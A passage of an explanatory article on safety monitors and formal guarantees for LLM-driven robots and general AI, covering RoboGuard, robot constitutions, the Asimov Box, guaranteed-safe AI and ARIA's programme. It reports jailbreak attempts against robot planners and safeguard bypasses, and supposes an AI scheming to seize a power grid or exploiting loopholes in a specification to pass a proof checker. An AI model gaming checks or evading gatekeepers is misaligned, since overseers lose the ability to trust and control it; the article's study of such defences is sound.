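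The language model also decides whether the arm should take extra care near an object and whether it must keep its load upright. Extra care means a smaller α, so the hand approaches the boundary more slowly. The filter penalises tilting but doesn't forbid it, because a strict rule might leave the arm with no permitted command. In the tests, the penalty cut the typical rotation speed by about 75%, but it doesn't guarantee that a cup won't spill.

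A person steered the arm by remote control through 40 test movements for each version of the filter. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with one that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it broke none in any test. When learned controllers ran the arm in a kitchen, the filter prevented it from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

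The zero covers only violations of constraints the system had generated. To test those constraints, Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 correct ones. GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. At those rates, a scene that needs 100 constraints would get 99 of them and about 66 unnecessary ones. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones, but each makes the arm less useful. The researchers had adjusted their questions until the answers on this kind of test were accurate enough, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

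Nothing in the scenes moved except the arm and its load. A cook who reached across the table would have been outside the test.

### Writing rules for the scene at hand

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules nearly as broad as Asimov's. It presents RoboGuard, a system that monitors robots that plan with a language model. In the experiments, RoboGuard had three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

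The robot keeps a map of regions it can travel to and objects it can reach from them. A second language model, which is not given the user's instructions, takes the rules and the map as input. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the scene and writes the result in temporal logic. If a person is standing in region 3, for example, it might write a formula that forbids the robot from ever taking the action "go to region 3". If the robot later detects another person, the model writes new formulas.

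The remaining steps use standard formal methods. Software translates the proposed plan into the same logic and converts the safety formulas into a finite-state automaton that reads the plan one action at a time. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. If not, the safety formulas take precedence. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this step as following the original plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm discards the whole plan and returns the formulas.

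The final plan has been proved to always satisfy the safety formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The robot's safety therefore depends on whether those formulas match what the designer meant.

| Step | Filter by Brunke and colleagues | RoboGuard | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what is in the scene | Vision software labels objects | The robot's map lists objects and regions | Learned software, which can be wrong |
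| Decide what would be unsafe | GPT-4o answers questions about pairs of objects | GPT-4o applies the written rules to the map | A language model's guess |
| Write the constraint | Software fits a shape to camera data | GPT-4o writes a formula | Measurement in the first, a guess in the second |
| Enforce the constraint | The barrier inequality limits each command | The automaton checks each plan | Proof, except for the upright rule |

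Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard end to end in simulated offices and outdoor areas, using deliberate attempts to make the robot misbehave. The attempts covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including driving into a person and blocking an emergency exit. In one set of tests, 92.3% of the attempts succeeded against the unprotected planner, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. In the hardest tests, 5.2% still succeeded, more than the "below 3%" given in the paper's abstract. The robot still completed all of its harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked every harmful plan, but the scenes were simpler.

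Since the theorem covers enforcement, Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures to missing or inadequate formulas. In some tests, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the failure rate in one comparison rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the theorem still held. The planner also used GPT-4o, so it and this model may miss some of the same dangers.

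An action such as "go to region 3" also doesn't specify a speed or path. A robot could satisfy every formula and still knock somebody over on the way, so it would need a distance monitor as well. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that temporal logic may not be suitable when safety depends on how the robot moves, and that RoboGuard needs an accurate map.

### Scoring robot constitutions

Some researchers use rules in English instead of formulas. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can take such rules as part of its input. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, call a set of these rules a constitution.

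The constitutions came from examples of things going wrong. For some examples, one model looked at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and another model edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. Other examples came from hospital injury reports. An automatic process then amended the rules to handle awkward cases, which raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

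The scores come from the ASIMOV benchmark, which the team built from the same kinds of material. A typical question describes a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway before students change classes, and asks whether it is undesirable to leave without putting up warning signs. The collection has nearly 3 million instructions or actions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them. With the best constitution, answers matched people's judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or with none.

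This measures agreement with people and doesn't prove anything about a robot. The model's answers still differed from people's on about one question in six, though not all of these differences would lead to injuries, because "undesirable" is broader than "unsafe". A model can also answer a question correctly and then act differently, as Grover's experiment showed.

In a companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) generated constitutions from 824 works of science fiction and popular science. These raised agreement with people from 79.4% to 95.8% on questions based on the same sort of stories. The test has only 264 labelled answers and uses only those on which people agreed, so it leaves out the hardest dilemmas. The researchers write that their constitutions are for research only, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

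### The Asimov Box

A checker that reads the user's instructions may accept a misleading explanation of their purpose. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026), in *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*, propose a checker that never receives those instructions. The Princeton team took the idea from nuclear verification, where inspectors use instruments split into two parts, one from the inspectors and one from the inspected country.

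In the Asimov Box design, the robot's language model tries to help the user and produces a sequence of commands. A one-way connection carries these to a separate unit, which checks them against the rules and may amend them before they reach the motors. RoboGuard also keeps the user's words away from its rule-writing model, but the Asimov Box is meant to provide this separation in hardware as well as software.

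If the checking procedure, KnowDanger, finds with enough certainty that a plan is safe, the robot carries it out. If KnowDanger finds the plan unsafe or can't verify it, it silently discards the plan. If a test could settle the matter, the robot runs the test and checks again, but only when the result is likely to change the decision by enough to justify the test. In the team's example, a user tells a robot to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium, and the robot has a scale and a Geiger counter. The scale would be enough to tell which, since uranium is about seven times as dense as aluminium.

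This is an advance on monitors that rely on cameras. Similarly, a thermometer could distinguish a mug of boiling water from an identical mug of cold tea, but somebody has to anticipate that temperature matters and give the robot one.

KnowDanger uses an earlier method called KnowNo to decide when it is certain enough. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains how KnowNo works. A language model scores several possible actions. Engineers use examples with known answers to set a threshold, so that the actions scoring above it include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If more than one action scores above the threshold, the robot asks for help.

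That probability is mathematically guaranteed only if new instructions resemble the examples. A user trying to misuse the robot will probably choose instructions that don't. In KnowNo, "correct" means what the user wanted, which may be harmful. The Asimov Box would need examples that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, and the result would still allow some errors.

The team has demonstrated KnowDanger on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The presentation includes no success rates, no count of dangerous plans that got through, and no proof about the box as a whole.

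Keeping the user's words from the checker can also hide facts that it needs. Suppose a user tells the robot that she is allergic to nuts and asks for a snack. If the robot's language model mistakenly chooses peanuts, the checker can't catch the error because it has no record of the allergy. And if the checker blocks a plan to help somebody who has fallen without reporting it, nobody may realise that the robot isn't coming.

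## The dispute over safety proofs for general-purpose AI

A monitor can prove that a robot obeys a constraint, but not that the constraint suits the robot's situation. Some researchers nevertheless expect mathematical proofs to guarantee the safety even of AI systems more intelligent than people. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the strongest version of this claim. It proposes building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people, and argues that this is the only way to guarantee safety.

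Tegmark and Omohundro start from the idea that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People can therefore require a proof of safety with each action the AI recommends, and carry out the action only if a checker accepts the proof, without having to understand how the AI reached its decision. The hospital robot's distance test similarly ignores how the steering software chose a command. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from distances to anything an AI might do, because they think "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

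### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop this into a research plan. Their 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, Stuart Russell, and Joseph Halpern, whose definition of causation underlies one of the definitions of harm described earlier. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
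- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It is the requirement ψ.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model contains most of the environment assumption φ. It can include a drink's temperature and the effect of that temperature on skin, so unlike the tools that verify neural networks, it can distinguish a mug of boiling water from an identical mug of cold tea.

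Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

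They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so the training data contain the assumptions | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
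| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also examine the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The levels don't measure feasibility. Collision-avoidance proofs for ground robots use a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier, the level for machine-checked proofs. The robot constitutions written in English are level 2 specifications because a neural network interprets them. A level 4 specification is a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise concepts such as "child". "Do not harm a human" would need a specification of at least level 6, which covers comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise.

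One of their examples is a household robot. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model consists of the layouts of homes, the tasks to be done and the limits on the robot's behaviour. This sketch leaves out hot drinks, staircases and allergies, but by their own definition, the world model should cover every potential effect that matters to the specification. For "no harm", it would have to include almost everything in the house and a good deal about the residents' bodies.

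### Modelling kitchens and cells

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build such a model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the state of the world when the proof begins. Suppose a household robot offers a guest a biscuit. Whether it harms her may depend on a trace of peanut in the biscuit and on antibodies in her blood, neither of which the robot can measure.

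Others object to particular parts of the plan. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals that depend on modelling biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what much of the RNA in the human body does.

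Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered some of these objections. They argue that current physics is accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that the specification can forbid a system to leave those conditions. That seems a sufficient reply to Goertzel, at least for a household robot, because a discovery about quantum gravity is unlikely to change how hot tea burns skin. But they concede Dickson's point about initial conditions. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that can only come from observation.

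They offer three further replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a robot takes ten steps a second and its world model is wrong at most once in a million steps. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a shift without a model error is about 75%. Raising that to 99.9% requires a model that is wrong at most about once in 288 million steps. The calculation is sound, but the guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the model's error rate, ε, which someone still has to justify.

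Their second reply is that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This argument has some force when applied to an AI that schemes to take over a power grid, but much less when applied to a robot that scalds someone, because a machine can cause an accident without predicting it. Even a scheming AI needs only one plan that works, while the proof has to cover every action the checker would allow. The AI's world model might also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

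Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Regulators and the public could then at least see and challenge them. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a requirement, presumably no other method can ensure it either. By this argument, though, it may be impossible to guarantee that a robot obeys "do not harm a human". The choice would then be between not deploying the robot and accepting weaker evidence.

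Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of things each person might do and verifying the system against all of them, as the proofs about ground robots do. This works for collisions, but if the set includes a guest eating whatever she finds, nobody can prove that a robot that brings food into the house is harmless.

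Both sides agree on many narrower uses. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser with a list of forbidden sequences doesn't need a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much broader version that would reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to health. This version would need the biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers far out of reach.

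Hatfield-Dodds also likes using AI to write verified software. But he thinks that those who built only verified tools, instead of generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors who didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the effort comes at the beginning, and that once researchers have good specifications and tools, they can verify each new system with fairly little work. This reply is more convincing for a firewall than for a household robot, which needs new assumptions for every home. Dalrymple and colleagues also soften Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that theirs is the only path. They accept that there may be other routes to a guarantee, and recommend a portfolio of methods that includes testing.

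### Five obstacles to verified AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, approach the subject as specialists in formal methods. They identify five challenges, which apply to a robot roughly as follows:

- **Environment modelling:** someone has to describe the people and objects around the robot.
- **Formal specification:** someone has to write "harm" as a formula.
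- **System modelling:** the proof needs a usable description of a neural network with billions of parameters.
- **Computational engines:** the software that searches for proofs has to finish in a reasonable time.
- **Correct-by-construction design:** engineers would like to build a system that meets its requirement from the start, instead of checking it afterwards.

They don't consider these challenges fatal, and they propose principles for dealing with each. Sanjit Seshia later co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, which draws on an updated version of this work with 15 principles.

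One principle is to write the requirement for the whole system instead of for each part. An engineer can require that a car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian". Verification then only has to cover how the car behaves when its vision software is right and when it is wrong. Another principle is to have software work out the contracts between components, since learned components often come without any.

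For cars, stating the requirement for the whole system avoids the hardest definition, because a collision can be defined by positions. This doesn't help with a household robot that must do no harm, because the requirement for the whole system would still have to define "harm". Errors in perception also remain, but they move from ψ into φ, as assumptions about how often and in what ways the vision software fails.

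### What ARIA has paid for

The largest public test of guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, was first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027 and originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

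ARIA began by funding the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes plans to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams that would build the software and its user interfaces. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect the values of the people they affect. In April 2025, nine teams started work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

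ARIA had offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning the gatekeeper would need, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but it then stopped the selection and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the required abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money.

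ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. It turned to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs the programme.

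In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks. By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. In its call for further proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked security proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each verified system.

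ARIA's programme page gives the most detail about the results of a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing products with industrial partners. The page doesn't report any physical system operating under a safety guarantee.

ARIA says it made the change because of urgency and the need for faster feedback, so the change isn't an admission that physical guarantees are impossible. But the programme has moved towards problems where ψ and φ are easier to write. For example, a firewall's requirement can list which messages may pass, without a theory of human injury. Ammann still lists robots among people as a possible application, but the physical funding round has been cancelled, so the programme will probably end without testing a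 requirement as broad as "do not harm".

Ammann does mention harm in describing the theory work, where a specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A robot that blocked a fire exit because its battery was flat would meet this specification, as it would other definitions that use inaction as the default.

### When AI writes the proofs

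The advocates' strongest new argument is how quickly AI has learned to prove theorems. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and predicted that AI could take over much of it. AI's progress in mathematics has since supported that prediction to a surprising degree.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each unsolved for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that an AI model generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. Lean is a language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", but Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contain that word.

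Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing. He notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports further results from GPT-6 Astra in September, and advances at Anthropic and Google. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues) describes the first large-scale evaluation of whether AI can solve open problems by writing formal proofs.

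Machine checking matters because a language model can write a convincing proof that is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems as ordinary mathematical text. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. Lean checks each step of a proof written in its language, so a reader doesn't have to trust the AI and needs to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

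The evidence is less clear for verified software. Ammann cites an AI model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This shows how fast AI can write code, but not how often it can prove the code correct. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which explains ARIA's cybersecurity call, treats it as an open question whether AI-enabled formal methods can secure critical software at the scale and speed industry needs.

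Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Two of the problems that OpenAI's model solved come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and specialists had agreed what they meant long before any AI attempted them, so the theorem's ψ was settled in advance. Its φ consisted of the axioms of mathematics, which don't depend on conditions in the physical world. People then only had to check that the Lean statement matched the original problem.

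A robot's designers have neither advantage. Suppose they ask an AI to write driving software for the corridor cart, along with a proof that the cart never shares a cell with a person. The AI could easily write a program that never moves the cart, with a one-line proof. Dalrymple argues that AI systems find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of errors in the code, but if ψ has a loophole, the checker will accept a program that exploits it, and a more powerful search will find more loopholes.

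Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps with one of the five challenges described by Seshia and colleagues, the computational engines. It may also help with correct-by-construction design, since an AI that writes a program can write its proof at the same time. It helps much less with modelling the environment or specifying harm. Ammann accepts this, writing that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of her programme therefore aims to help people write and audit these specifications and assumptions.

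Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to draft specifications, criticise them and look for cases in which two versions disagree. For example, one version might forbid a robot to hand anyone a drink above 60 °C, while another forbids this only for children. An AI could point out that the two versions differ on whether the robot may hand an adult a fresh coffee. Deciding whether it should be allowed to is much easier than judging whether a formula is right, but a person still has to decide, and the AI may not produce the case that matters.

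Much of the work of justifying φ is physical. Somebody has to measure how well the brakes work on a wet floor, how fast visitors' children run and how often the camera misses a glass door. An AI can plan these measurements and analyse the results, but it cannot replace them with reasoning.

### Proofs and safety cases

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power usually write safety cases rather than rely on a single theorem to show that a system is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

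A safety case for the hospital robot could include the theorem about passive safety, but it would also need evidence that the theorem applies on this ward:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The robot never touches anyone while moving, if φ is true | A machine-checked proof |
| People on the ward move at no more than 1.6 m/s | Measurements, and a rule for visiting hours |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² | Tests on wet and dry floors |
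| The robot doesn't block fire exits | A separate proof, or a ban on using those corridors |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A judgement by the hospital and its regulator |

Nothing in the theorem corresponds to the last claim. A safety case can address harm without a formula for it, because people can examine injury records, compare the robot with a human porter and decide whether the risk is worth taking. They can also reject the case if it omits a hazard such as hot drinks.

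That flexibility is also its weakness. A proof checker rejects an argument with a missing step, but a committee may accept one because it is well written or because its members overlook the same things as the developer. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases with quantitative guarantees, which can be supported by tests, theory or both.

If the proof is flawless but the evidence supports φ with only 99% confidence over a year, the hospital can be only 99% confident of the guarantee. Another month of brake tests might raise that figure, but a better proof wouldn't.

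For a general-purpose AI, "a given context" is harder to specify. A hospital can list what its delivery robot will do and where, but the developer of a model that can write software, give medical advice and control a robot arm can't list every use. The model's safety case has to rely on broad claims about its behaviour, or on limits that rule out some uses.

Anyone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Ammann makes this point about regulators. The hospital would likewise have to confirm that its robot is running the software version that the developer verified.
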